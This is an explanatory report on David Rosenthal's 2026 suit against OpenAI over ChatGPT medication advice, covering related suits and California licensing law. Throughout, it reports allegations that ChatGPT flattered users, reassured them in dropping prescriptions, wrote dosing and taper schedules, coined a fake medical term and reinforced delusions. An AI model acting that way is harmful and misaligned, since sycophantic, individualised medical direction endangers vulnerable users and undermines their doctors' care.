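# David Rosenthal's lawsuit against OpenAI over medication advice from ChatGPT

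## The lawsuit, its allegations and the legal terms needed to follow it

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026 over medication advice he says he got from its chatbot, ChatGPT. He alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how to dose them, and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor's prescriptions. He then had a mental health crisis and went into hospital, for which he holds OpenAI responsible. He also argues that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine, which requires a licence in California.

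The allegations are one side's account. The main public report of them is CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, from mid-October 2026, whose full headline ends with the words "lawsuit alleges". According to CBS News, the suit alleges that OpenAI broke California law when ChatGPT advised a man on treatment for his "mental health struggles". That phrase could cover anything from insomnia to psychosis and does not give a diagnosis. The case is a civil suit, in which a private person asks a court for a remedy, rather than a criminal prosecution.

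### The parties and the court

Rosenthal is the plaintiff (the person suing), and OpenAI is the defendant. "OpenAI" refers to a group of legal entities, and plaintiffs differ in whom they sue. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). It is unclear whether Rosenthal also sued Altman.

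Rosenthal, a Washington man, has an obvious reason to sue in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. His case could start there in either the Superior Court, which is a state court, or the federal district court for Northern California. The federal court can hear disputes under state law if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The state court is more likely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists five private complaints against the company for 13 and 14 October, four of which went to the Superior Court. The choice matters because only a state case can join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that puts similar suits before one judge.

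Rosenthal's suit is easy to confuse with others from the same weeks. Bernard and Hendrix counted 13 new complaints on those two October days, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, and his is not among them. He may have filed on a different day, or their list may be incomplete. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy organisation, announced three suits on behalf of Mathias Habib, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Hill's and Works's suits, like Rosenthal's, concern people who survived a mental health crisis that they blame on ChatGPT. The announcement does not mention Rosenthal, and there is no sign that the organisation represents him. Its claims about manipulation, dependency and defective design are therefore those of its clients, and his complaint may not include them.

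The case number, his lawyers' names, the full list of his legal claims and the remedy he wants are not known. California generally allows two years to sue for a personal injury, so a suit filed in October 2026 appears to be in time for anything that happened in 2025.

### What Rosenthal alleges about 2025

Rosenthal's allegations cover ChatGPT's guidance on choosing and dosing drugs, and its reassurance about departing from a doctor's orders. The conversations may not have followed this order, and no public timeline gives their dates or number.

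Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications. That could mean it listed the drugs doctors commonly use for a condition, as a textbook does, compared the side effects of two drugs, or recommended a drug for him based on his symptoms and history. The licensing argument is strongest for the last kind of help, which is closest to what happens in a doctor's appointment. What is publicly known of the allegation fits any of the three, so the exact wording of Rosenthal's questions and ChatGPT's answers matters a good deal.

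A dosing instruction specifies how much of a drug to take and how often, and sometimes how fast to raise or lower the amount. The printed label gives a standard range. A doctor picks a dose, usually within that range, after considering the patient's age, weight, kidney and liver function, other drugs and past reactions. "The usual starting dose is 10 milligrams" and "take 10 milligrams tonight" contain the same number, but only the second is an instruction to a particular person. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT told him how to dose his medications, which sounds more like the second, but only the chats can confirm that.

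The allegation that ChatGPT reassured Rosenthal implies that a doctor had already prescribed medication and that he had decided on his own to disregard the prescriptions. The replies could still have mattered, since people often reverse such decisions, and he might have called the doctor if ChatGPT had urged him to. But this is a weaker charge than alleging that the idea came from ChatGPT. In another suit, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced her anti-seizure drug. There is no basis for assuming that ChatGPT designed a similar plan for Rosenthal.

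It is also unclear what "disregarding" a prescription meant. He might never have filled it, or he might have stopped a drug he was already taking, changed the dose, or added something the doctor had not ordered. These carry different risks, and stopping some psychiatric drugs suddenly can itself cause symptoms. A plausible reading of the three allegations together is that he replaced his doctor's plan with one he worked out with a chatbot, but this is an inference from a short summary.

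Rosenthal alleges that he was hospitalized for a mental health crisis after these exchanges. Hospital records should make the stay fairly easy to prove, but proving that the advice caused the crisis is much harder, because someone already under treatment for his mental health might have had one anyway.

### How a chatbot's answers become personal

The language model in ChatGPT generates each reply from the text it is given, which includes the current conversation and OpenAI's standing instructions. ChatGPT's memory feature saves details from earlier chats, or retrieves passages from them, and adds them to that text. A user who mentioned a drug in March can therefore get an answer in June that takes the drug into account, even though the model itself stores nothing about him between chats.

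A ChatGPT answer can sound as if it came from a clinician who knows the patient, but it depends on what the user typed or uploaded. If Rosenthal left out a second drug or an earlier manic episode, the model had no other source for that information. OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Health, its service for connecting medical records, until January 2026, after the events he describes.

Related suits already involve ChatGPT's memory feature. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Lines alleges that OpenAI's systems stored his messages and built a "psychiatric profile" that shaped later replies. Nelson's parents make a similar allegation about their son's history of drug use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose*. It is unknown whether Rosenthal had memory switched on. Even without it, ChatGPT could have tailored its answers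 to him within a single long conversation, because everything he had recently typed was already in the text.

### What remains unknown

The complaint does not seem to be in free circulation, and without it most of the details that would let an outsider judge the case are missing:

- The drugs. They could be prescription medicines, products sold over the counter, supplements or some mixture. An answer that is harmless for one drug can be dangerous for another.
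- The diagnosis, if he had one, and what his doctor had prescribed for it. Without these nobody can say how far ChatGPT's alleged advice departed from ordinary care.
- How he obtained the drugs. If he needed a prescription and another clinician wrote it, then a licensed professional stood between the chatbot and the pill. If he used an old supply or an unregulated seller, nobody did.
- The model. GPT-4o, which most of the related suits name, was ChatGPT's default until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. A complaint about "ChatGPT in 2025" could concern either, or both.
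- The wording of the chats, including any warnings and any advice to see a doctor. This is probably the most important gap, because every allegation above is a paraphrase.
- The hospital stay: how long it lasted, whether he went in voluntarily, and what the doctors there thought had brought on the crisis.

Any reply OpenAI has made specifically to Rosenthal belongs on the same list. The company has responded to other plaintiffs, but those responses don't address his chats.

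### The legal terms

A *complaint* is the document that opens a civil suit. It sets out the facts as the plaintiff sees them, his legal grounds and what he wants from the court. His lawyers write it before the other side has answered, and they choose what to quote. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from a related suit, opens with a ChatGPT message praising a sick man's "careful recliner-based micro-recovery", one of several hundred messages that the lawyers call "personalized and inaccurate medical advice". A quotation like that is far more informative than a summary, but the statements around it are still allegations, and the defence may point to other messages. Complaints are normally public records, so anyone who knows the court and the case number can ask for Rosenthal's.

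A *cause of action* is a legal ground for asking a court for a remedy, usually money but sometimes an order that the defendant change its conduct. The same events can support several. eWeek reported that Nelson's parents rely on five: wrongful death, negligence, a defect in ChatGPT's design, a failure to warn of its risks, and unlicensed medical advice. Each has its own requirements for proof, so one can fail while another survives. Rosenthal must tie his unlicensed-medicine argument to a cause of action, because breaking a statute does not by itself entitle an injured person to sue. He may also have to explain why California's licensing law should apply to advice given to a man from Washington.

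OpenAI's earliest chance to end a case in state court is a *demurrer*, a request to dismiss a claim because it fails in law even if every alleged fact is true. The judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true but does not assume his legal conclusions are correct. A judge would therefore assume that ChatGPT gave Rosenthal dosing instructions, but would not have to assume that giving them was practising medicine. If the demurrer succeeds, the judge often lets the plaintiff rewrite the complaint. If it fails, the case continues with nothing yet proved, although news reports sometimes present such a ruling as a win on the merits. Federal courts have a similar procedure, the motion to dismiss, in which the judge also asks whether the alleged facts make the claim plausible.

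*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. In Rosenthal's case it would break down into four questions:

1. Did OpenAI owe a duty of care to a user who asked its chatbot about drugs?
2. Did the company fall short of what a reasonably careful company would have done in designing, testing or supervising ChatGPT?
3. Was that failure a substantial factor in bringing about his crisis?
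4. What harm did he suffer?

The second question is more about OpenAI's conduct than the quality of any single answer. A company might not be negligent if its carefully built chatbot gave a bad reply, but it could be liable if it had ignored a known fault, even if most of the chatbot's replies were sound.

The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff bears it and must show that each element of his claim is more likely true than not. This standard is far lower than the criminal one, proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence that the advice caused the crisis were evenly balanced, Rosenthal would lose on that claim. Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, require the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. OpenAI must prove its own defences, for instance that Rosenthal's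 carelessness contributed to his injury.

Both sides would look for proof in the chat logs and medical records, which they can demand from each other before trial, in the stage called discovery. Medical records are normally confidential, but a plaintiff who sues over his mental health puts his condition in dispute, so OpenAI could ask for the relevant parts of his psychiatric history.

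## The other lawsuits against OpenAI over health and mental-health harm

Rosenthal sued fourteen months after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager, filed the case that started the current wave of suits against OpenAI. The early suits concerned suicide and delusion, and suits about medical advice did not begin until May 2026. Rosenthal's allegations are most like those in the medical-advice suits, although the injury he describes, a mental health crisis, is closer to those in the delusion cases. Most of the public information about all these suits comes from the plaintiffs' side.

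### Suicide and delusion

Adam Raine killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that they sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which holds a company responsible for a defective product even if the company was not careless. The main issue was how a chatbot should respond to someone at risk of suicide.

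On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. They alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings about its sycophancy. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven people had died by suicide, including 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The three survivors, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, blame ChatGPT for their delusions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes Irwin as a 30-year-old cybersecurity professional.

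Plaintiffs filed more cases of both kinds in 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported that a Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's suicide. Other plaintiffs say a user's delusions endangered someone else. In a California suit covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous.

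In one of the delusion cases, a plaintiff named Chesterton alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her delusional beliefs until she had a psychotic break on a family holiday in July 2025. She then completed a partial hospitalization programme, tried to go back to work, and has been on medical leave since a setback in January, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Rosenthal also alleges a crisis followed by hospital care, but he attributes his to advice about medication. The public summary of his complaint doesn't include a claim that ChatGPT gave him false beliefs about the world.

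Two of the psychiatric suits come from men who already had a diagnosis. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He survived. His complaint is reportedly the first to focus on OpenAI's effect on disabled people, according to So (2026) in *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*. The other man, Jacquez, sued in Alameda County, California.

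A plaintiff's existing illness makes causation harder to prove, and probably will in Rosenthal's case. But it can also help the plaintiff, because a company that expects ill people to use its product may have to take more care.

### Sam Nelson's overdose

The medical-advice suits began on 12 May 2026, when Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued over the death of their son, Samuel Nelson. Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. The 57-page complaint includes chat screenshots from April 2023 to the morning of his death, according to PPC Land (2026). Readers can therefore check some of ChatGPT's wording, which they cannot yet do in Rosenthal's case.

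Nelson first used ChatGPT for homework and general questions. In January 2024 he began asking whether he could safely combine various substances, and a screenshot from that April shows ChatGPT refusing to discuss recreational drugs. OpenAI released GPT-4o the next month. His parents allege that ChatGPT then stopped refusing and gave him increasingly specific help. ChatGPT set out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, and later offered him two plans for lowering his tolerance to a substance. His use grew from a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 to about 1,400.

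Bloomberg Law quotes an allegation in another lawsuit that ChatGPT "assisted him to choose his next drug" and based its suggestions on the experience he wanted. Rosenthal makes a similar allegation, but about choosing and dosing medications.

On the day Nelson died, ChatGPT warned him that a certain kind of mixture stops people's breathing. Later in the same conversation, his parents allege, it recommended a drug for his nausea that created that risk. It did not tell him to get medical help as his symptoms grew worse, and his mother found him unresponsive that afternoon. The screenshots are strong evidence if they are complete. A reader without medical training can see that the recommendation contradicts the warning, and the warning makes it hard to argue that the model lacked the relevant information.

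His parents' full list runs to nine causes of action, partly because they plead design defect and failure to warn twice each, as strict liability and as negligence. Besides wrongful death and negligence based on unlicensed practice, it includes:

- a claim under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL)
- a claim that Altman personally took over the safety work before GPT-4o's release and did it carelessly
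- a survival action, which lets an estate pursue claims the dead person could have brought

The plaintiffs want compensation, punitive damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT refuse questions about illicit drugs and end conversations during medical crises. The order would also suspend ChatGPT Health until independent reviewers certify that it is safe, a demand their lawyers repeat in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. OpenAI has replied that Nelson used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

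Nelson's case is a poor guide to one part of Rosenthal's because Nelson was taking drugs recreationally, and ChatGPT's advice did not contradict a doctor's plan. A ruling for his parents might establish that OpenAI can be liable for a chatbot's dosing advice, but it would leave open what OpenAI owes a patient who has decided to ignore a prescription.

### Scott Winters's pulmonary embolism

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, nearly died on 13 July 2025 of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He sued in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him to stay in a recliner at home instead of seeing a doctor.

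Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors were dismissing his symptoms. His early questions to ChatGPT were general. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test and offering a treatment plan, and in March it wrote a daily dosing schedule for two supplements. His lawyers, including those at Tech Justice Law, chart how often ChatGPT referred him to a professional and argue that the referrals disappeared as he used it more.

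On 8 June 2025 Winters became dizzy while preaching and had to abandon his sermon. Emergency staff thought he was stable, so he went home and described the episode to ChatGPT. It diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a recovery plan that kept him reclining. Two days later he was too dizzy to stand and had to crawl to the bathroom. ChatGPT explained how to get back to the recliner and, he alleges, did not tell him to seek help.

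That month he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, and ChatGPT praised him for doing something "incredibly brave". Hours before the embolism, it told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous". His lawyers say the pain was the start of the embolism.

Winters also alleges that ChatGPT advised him on psychiatric drugs, a claim that bears more directly on Rosenthal's case. He says it recommended one antidepressant over the alternatives, approved taking it with another, and told him when to take hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. He alleges that it gave little warning about combining the antidepressants and did not suggest asking a pharmacist. ChatGPT had shown some caution in an earlier exchange, saying that medication could help "with a skilled provider". But Winters does not blame these drugs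 for the embolism, so a court could find that the drug advice was bad but did not cause his main injury.

Winters's medical records support parts of his account. According to his complaint, hospital doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he was not moving enough, and one wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia. Occupational therapists noted that Winters had relied on "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT". These notes are stronger evidence than his recollection alone because clinicians wrote them while treating him, before he sued.

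According to the records, the doctors thought that smaller embolisms might have caused his earlier symptoms at home. If so, he already had clots before ChatGPT gave the worst of its advice to stay still, and his time in the recliner matters less to his case. The better argument would then be that ChatGPT kept him from seeing a doctor who might have found the clots.

Winters pleads eight causes of action. The first seven are the same as those of Nelson's parents, without their two claims that depend on a death. The eighth is an unusual claim that OpenAI invaded his privacy by interfering with his thinking. He asks for damages and for an order requiring OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, suspend its consumer health products pending an independent audit, and make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis or treatment. His lawyers seem to have reused text from death cases, because they refer to a "fatal injury"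 and ask for "survival damages", which belong to the estates of people who have died. They can probably correct these errors, but OpenAI is likely to point them out.

### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medication

The lawsuit most similar to Rosenthal's came later the same month, on 27 October 2026, when the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure. Wan lived in Seattle, and Rosenthal was also a Washington state resident.

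Wan had had epilepsy since youth. Around 2021, her medication became less effective and she began having seizures almost daily. She took disability leave from Amazon and stayed mostly at home. She started using ChatGPT in 2023, and by 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with it in Chinese, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026), which drew on *New York Times* reporting. Wan told ChatGPT she saw it "as a friend".

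She used ChatGPT to draft messages asking her doctor for a lower dose of an antidepressant. She also asked whether they could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that". It called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" and said that some doctors tolerate the practice. Several medical professionals told the *Times* that they had never heard the term, which ChatGPT had apparently made up.

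That exchange seems to concern the antidepressant, whereas the family blames Wan's death on the schedule for reducing her epilepsy drug. The exchange is good evidence of how ChatGPT responded when she proposed departing from a prescription, but the schedule is more relevant to what killed her. Her parents, too, accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, Law360 reported.

Wan's family has an easier causal link to prove than Rosenthal does, because a mental health crisis has many more possible causes than a seizure. Doctors know that cutting an anti-seizure drug can cause seizures, and Wan died of one, although OpenAI could point out that she was having frequent seizures before the taper.

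### How Rosenthal's case compares

Far less is public about the claims in Rosenthal's and Wan's cases than about those in the other two.

| Case | Alleged advice | Alleged harm | Claims | Relief sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Choosing and dosing medications; reassurance when he disregarded prescriptions | Hospitalization for a mental health crisis | Unlicensed medical advice in breach of California law; full list unknown | Unknown | Filed October 2026; no known ruling |
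| Turner-Scott | Choosing, combining and dosing recreational drugs | Death of Sam Nelson by overdose | Nine, including design defect, failure to warn, unlicensed practice and wrongful death | Damages; refusals on illicit drugs; suspension of ChatGPT Health | Filed 12 May 2026; no known ruling |
| Winters | Diagnosis, rest at home, supplements and psychiatric drugs | Pulmonary embolism, which he survived | Eight, including design defect, failure to warn, unlicensed practice and invasion of privacy | Damages; refusals on diagnosis and treatment; suspension of consumer health products | Filed 22 July 2026; no known ruling |
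| Wan | Schedule for reducing an epilepsy drug | Death from a seizure | Include unlicensed practice; full list unclear | Unclear | Filed 27 October 2026; no known ruling |

The suits overlap with Rosenthal's in different ways. Nelson's parents and Winters allege that ChatGPT helped with choosing drugs, while Wan's family alleges that it supported departing from a doctor's orders. Winters and Wan, like Rosenthal, lived outside California. If a judge in either of their suits decides whether California's licensing law protects an out-of-state user, the ruling could be relevant to Rosenthal's case.

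The same two organisations represent Nelson's parents, Winters, Lines and the seven plaintiffs of November 2025, and they describe GPT-4o's design in much the same terms in each complaint. Because the ten complaints share lawyers and a theory, their similarity is weaker evidence of a defect than it would be if they had been written independently. The chats and medical records differ from person to person and deserve more attention than the shared passages.

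### How the coordinated proceeding works

The formal name of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco is Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431. The cases in it remain separate, each with its own plaintiff, evidence and possible damages. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, and the papers behind it show how this came about:

1. In November 2025 lawyers for the seven plaintiffs of 6 November asked to coordinate their cases with Raine's. They argued that all eight involved the same defendants and the same product, and that separate judges might give inconsistent rulings.
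2. Other plaintiffs' cases joined the list before the hearing. The court received notice of four "add-on" suits, including Jacquez's, which brought the total to twelve.
3. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it. He classed the cases as complex, recommended San Francisco as the site, and named the First Appellate District as the court to review rulings.
4. He paused all twelve until the court system had assigned a judge to run the proceeding. During the pause nobody could file motions about discovery or go further with challenges to the complaints, such as a demurrer.

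OpenAI supported coordination, which would let it argue the same points once in a single proceeding. Adam Raine's father opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order does not include their reasons, but plaintiffs with a case already under way often fear that coordination will slow it down.

The Judicial Council then ordered coordination, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and the proceeding brought together suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties. By May, Tech Justice Law's case list showed the Fox, Shamblin and Brooks suits in San Francisco, although all three had started in Los Angeles.

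A party normally has to ask for a later suit to be added to the proceeding. The other parties can object, and the judge considers whether the suit shares enough questions with the other cases and how far each has progressed. Judge Murphy left out a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton because lawyers had only listed it in an emailed spreadsheet, and he had no sign that they had given proper notice. He allowed them to raise it again with the judge who would run the proceeding.

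If Rosenthal joined, his lawyers could use internal OpenAI documents that other plaintiffs had already obtained, which would save a great deal of work. But his case would have to follow a common timetable, and the lead lawyers would make many of the decisions about shared issues.

One judge's ruling can affect every case in the group. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings in the proceeding. Product liability normally requires a product, so if the judge accepted on a demurrer that ChatGPT is a service instead, the strict product liability claims would probably fail in all the coordinated suits, while ordinary negligence claims could continue. A ruling that depended on one plaintiff's chats or medical history would affect the other cases much less.

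The original twelve lawsuits concern suicide, delusion and psychological decline, so the judge may rule on product liability well before deciding whether dosing advice counts as practising medicine. If Rosenthal has pleaded a product claim, an early ruling that ChatGPT is a product could help him, but it would not settle his licensing argument.

A trial judge's decision does not bind judges outside the proceeding, though they may find it persuasive. A published decision by the Court of Appeal would bind trial courts throughout California. Coordination also does not cover federal cases. The estate of the man who killed his mother has a separate federal suit against OpenAI, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let it proceed alongside the state case. He had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et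 al*.

### Where the proceeding stands

The proceeding had grown to 19 suits by about August 2026. By then, the court had appointed Rachel Lanier as co-lead counsel to help coordinate the plaintiffs' side, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. The firm expected more cases to join.

No demurrer ruling, trial date or settlement in the proceeding appears to be public. The lack of a ruling is weak evidence of how strong the claims are, since the February pause stopped challenges to the complaints and large proceedings take months to organise. The judge may try a few test cases first. A jury's verdict in one would not decide the others, but both sides would use it to estimate what the remaining cases were worth.

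Rosenthal's suit came after the count of 19 cases, and there is no public sign that it has joined them. It could be eligible to join if he filed in state court, because his account of a crisis following conversations with ChatGPT raises some of the same questions about design and warnings. OpenAI could also ask for it to be added.

### The suits by Florida and California

State attorneys general, who act for the public and do not have to represent an injured user, have also sued OpenAI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced in April 2026 that he would subpoena OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, Bloomberg Government reported. He sued the company on 1 June.

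The Florida Attorney General brings claims under the state's consumer protection statute and under common law, which comes from court decisions instead of legislation. He says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. This suggests his case is more about consumer protection and children than medication, and it is unclear whether his claims include medical advice.

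California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the eight state suits that Bernard and Hendrix counted in mid-October. It is unclear whether the California suit covers medical advice. If it does, it could matter a good deal to Rosenthal, because the attorney general can seek penalties and court orders under California's Unfair Competition Law without proving that ChatGPT injured any particular person. A court could then rule on whether OpenAI's conduct was lawful before anyone had established what caused Rosenthal's crisis. He would still have to prove his own injury to recover damages.

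## The argument that choosing drugs and doses is practising medicine

Rosenthal argues that ChatGPT did what only a licensed doctor may do. According to Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), a short Turkish report, his lawyers object that ChatGPT gave advice without a medical licence or any professional competence. Neither public account of his complaint names the statute he relies on, and CBS News refers only to "California law". It is probably section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Scott Winters cites in his own suit against OpenAI.

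Samanyolu Haber, unlike the American summary, reports that Rosenthal had a history of attention deficit and depression, began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry, and allegedly came to depend on it. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop a mood stabiliser that his doctor had prescribed. He then spent weeks in hospital. This account is second-hand and places his home in San Francisco, while other accounts place it in Washington state. The other details can be confirmed only by checking the complaint.

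### What section 2052 forbids

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it a crime to practise medicine without a certificate, which in this part of the code means a licence. It covers anyone who practises, tries to practise, or "advertises or holds himself or herself out as practicing" a way of treating the sick in California. It also covers anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" any person's physical or mental condition. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

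The second half suits Rosenthal better because it lists acts, so a person can violate it without pretending to be a doctor. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010) defines "diagnose" to include any attempt, paid or free, to establish whether someone has a disorder "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever". An unlicensed person who picks the right drug at the right dose has still prescribed it, so Rosenthal could prove a violation without proving that a doctor would have advised differently. He would need that evidence later, to show that the advice harmed him.

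But the general definitions in that chapter cover "diagnose" and not "treat" or "prescribe". If "treat" meant giving any advice about an illness, a mother who told her son to take an aspirin would be committing a crime, and courts try to avoid results like that. California judges also generally favour the defendant when a criminal statute has two equally reasonable meanings. A judge would therefore have to draw a line between talking about medicine and practising it, most naturally at the point where someone applies medical knowledge to a particular person's condition and tells him what to do about it.

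### Selecting a drug

Rosenthal's case would be strongest if he described his symptoms and ChatGPT inferred a disorder and named a drug for it, because on his theory that would be both a diagnosis and a prescription. If he instead told ChatGPT that he had depression and asked what people take for it, ChatGPT diagnosed nothing, and he would have to rely on "treats" or "prescribes for".

OpenAI could reply that prescribing means issuing an order that a pharmacist can fill, which ChatGPT cannot do. But the statute's wording is "prescribes for any ailment", and in ordinary English a person can prescribe rest or a diet. The narrow meaning would also let an unlicensed healer recommend any remedy, as long as he wrote no order for a pharmacist. The broad meaning seems better, although it still requires a recommendation to a particular patient, so a list of common antidepressants with their side effects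 would not be enough.

### Setting a dose

Dosing advice is probably Rosenthal's strongest ground. Setting a dose doesn't require a diagnosis, and a dose for one person's condition is hard to describe as anything but part of that person's treatment. If Rosenthal was already taking a drug on a doctor's orders, a new dose from ChatGPT would have replaced a licensed person's decision with an unlicensed one. Law360 reported that Bowen Wan's parents make a similar argument about the schedule for reducing her epilepsy drug.

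The alleged errors about drug interactions fit the statute less well. A statement that two drugs are safe together, even if false and dangerous, is general information about the drugs, of the kind found throughout drug reference works. It becomes advice to a patient if ChatGPT was telling Rosenthal that he could take both.

### Reassuring a patient who disregards a prescription

The wording of section 2052 supports Rosenthal least when a patient has already made a decision and someone else only approves of it. Approving is not obviously diagnosing, treating or prescribing, and friends and relatives do it all the time.

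Sections 2053.5 and 2053.6 give Rosenthal some help. They protect unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine from prosecution under section 2052 if they tell clients that they are unlicensed and avoid certain acts. One of those acts is recommending "the discontinuance of legend drugs or controlled substances" (legend drugs are prescription drugs) that a licensed practitioner prescribed. California lawmakers evidently thought advice to stop a prescribed drug was too risky to leave to unlicensed people, even when they had relaxed the rules on much else. If ChatGPT told Rosenthal that he was right to stop his mood stabiliser and gave clinical reasons, he can argue that this was advice about treatment.

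The argument has two weak points. Losing the protection does not make an act illegal, because the act must still fall within section 2052. Also, the public account of his claim uses "supporting", which is weaker than "recommending". *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, Tech Justice Law's complaint in Winters's case, raises the same exclusion but misstates it. Read literally, the paragraph describes OpenAI as *not* recommending that anyone stop a prescribed drug, whereas the argument depends on OpenAI having done so.

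### Whether a company can practise through software

Software cannot commit a crime, and Rosenthal is suing OpenAI. His theory has to be that the company practised medicine by means of ChatGPT.

The definitions partly support Rosenthal. In the 2010 text of the code, the California Legislature defined "person" to include corporations and other organisations, but allowed only natural persons to hold a licence. A company can therefore break the law but cannot obtain the licence that would make its conduct lawful. The American Medical Association also takes the view, in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, but its policy does not bind a court.

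An organisation has lost a section 2052 case before. The California Court of Appeal's *BMQA v. Andrews* concerns a permanent injunction that the state's medical board won against the Religious School of Natural Hygiene and its minister, Arthur Andrews, after the trial court found that their conduct was unlawful medical practice. But a person ran that school and could answer for what it did, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have read Rosenthal's messages and picked a drug for him. The company can argue that diagnosing and prescribing are acts of human judgement, and that the supplier of a general tool does neither, just like the publisher of a drug handbook.

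Winters's lawyers say the company acted through its "intentional design and monitoring processes". On that view, OpenAI practised medicine by building and running a system that gives each user an individual answer, even if no employee wrote the reply. The handbook comparison is weaker against this version of the argument, because every reader of a handbook gets the same page. But no California court appears to have ruled on this reading of the statute, which lawmakers wrote with human healers in mind.

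### What AB 489 adds

AB 489 is a 2025 California law about AI that gives the impression of being a licensed clinician. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) contains two main rules:

- Older laws that reserve professional titles and letters for licence holders now apply to a company that develops or deploys an AI system using them.
- An AI system may not use a "term, letter, or phrase" implying that its advice comes from a natural person with a health licence.

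Each use is a separate violation. The bill passed the Assembly 79–0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) recorded no known opposition.

AB 489 covers false impressions about who is giving the advice. A chatbot that identified itself as software and then recommended a dangerous dose would not appear to violate it. So none of the three acts Rosenthal alleges violates the law by itself. He would need a passage in the chats implying that the advice came from a licensed person, and neither public account mentions one.

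Winters's complaint has the same gap. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT implied it had a licence through its confident clinical tone and by drawing on his history, as a doctor with his records would. That is a very strained reading of the text, because confidence is not a "term, letter, or phrase" and Winters seems to have known he was using a chatbot.

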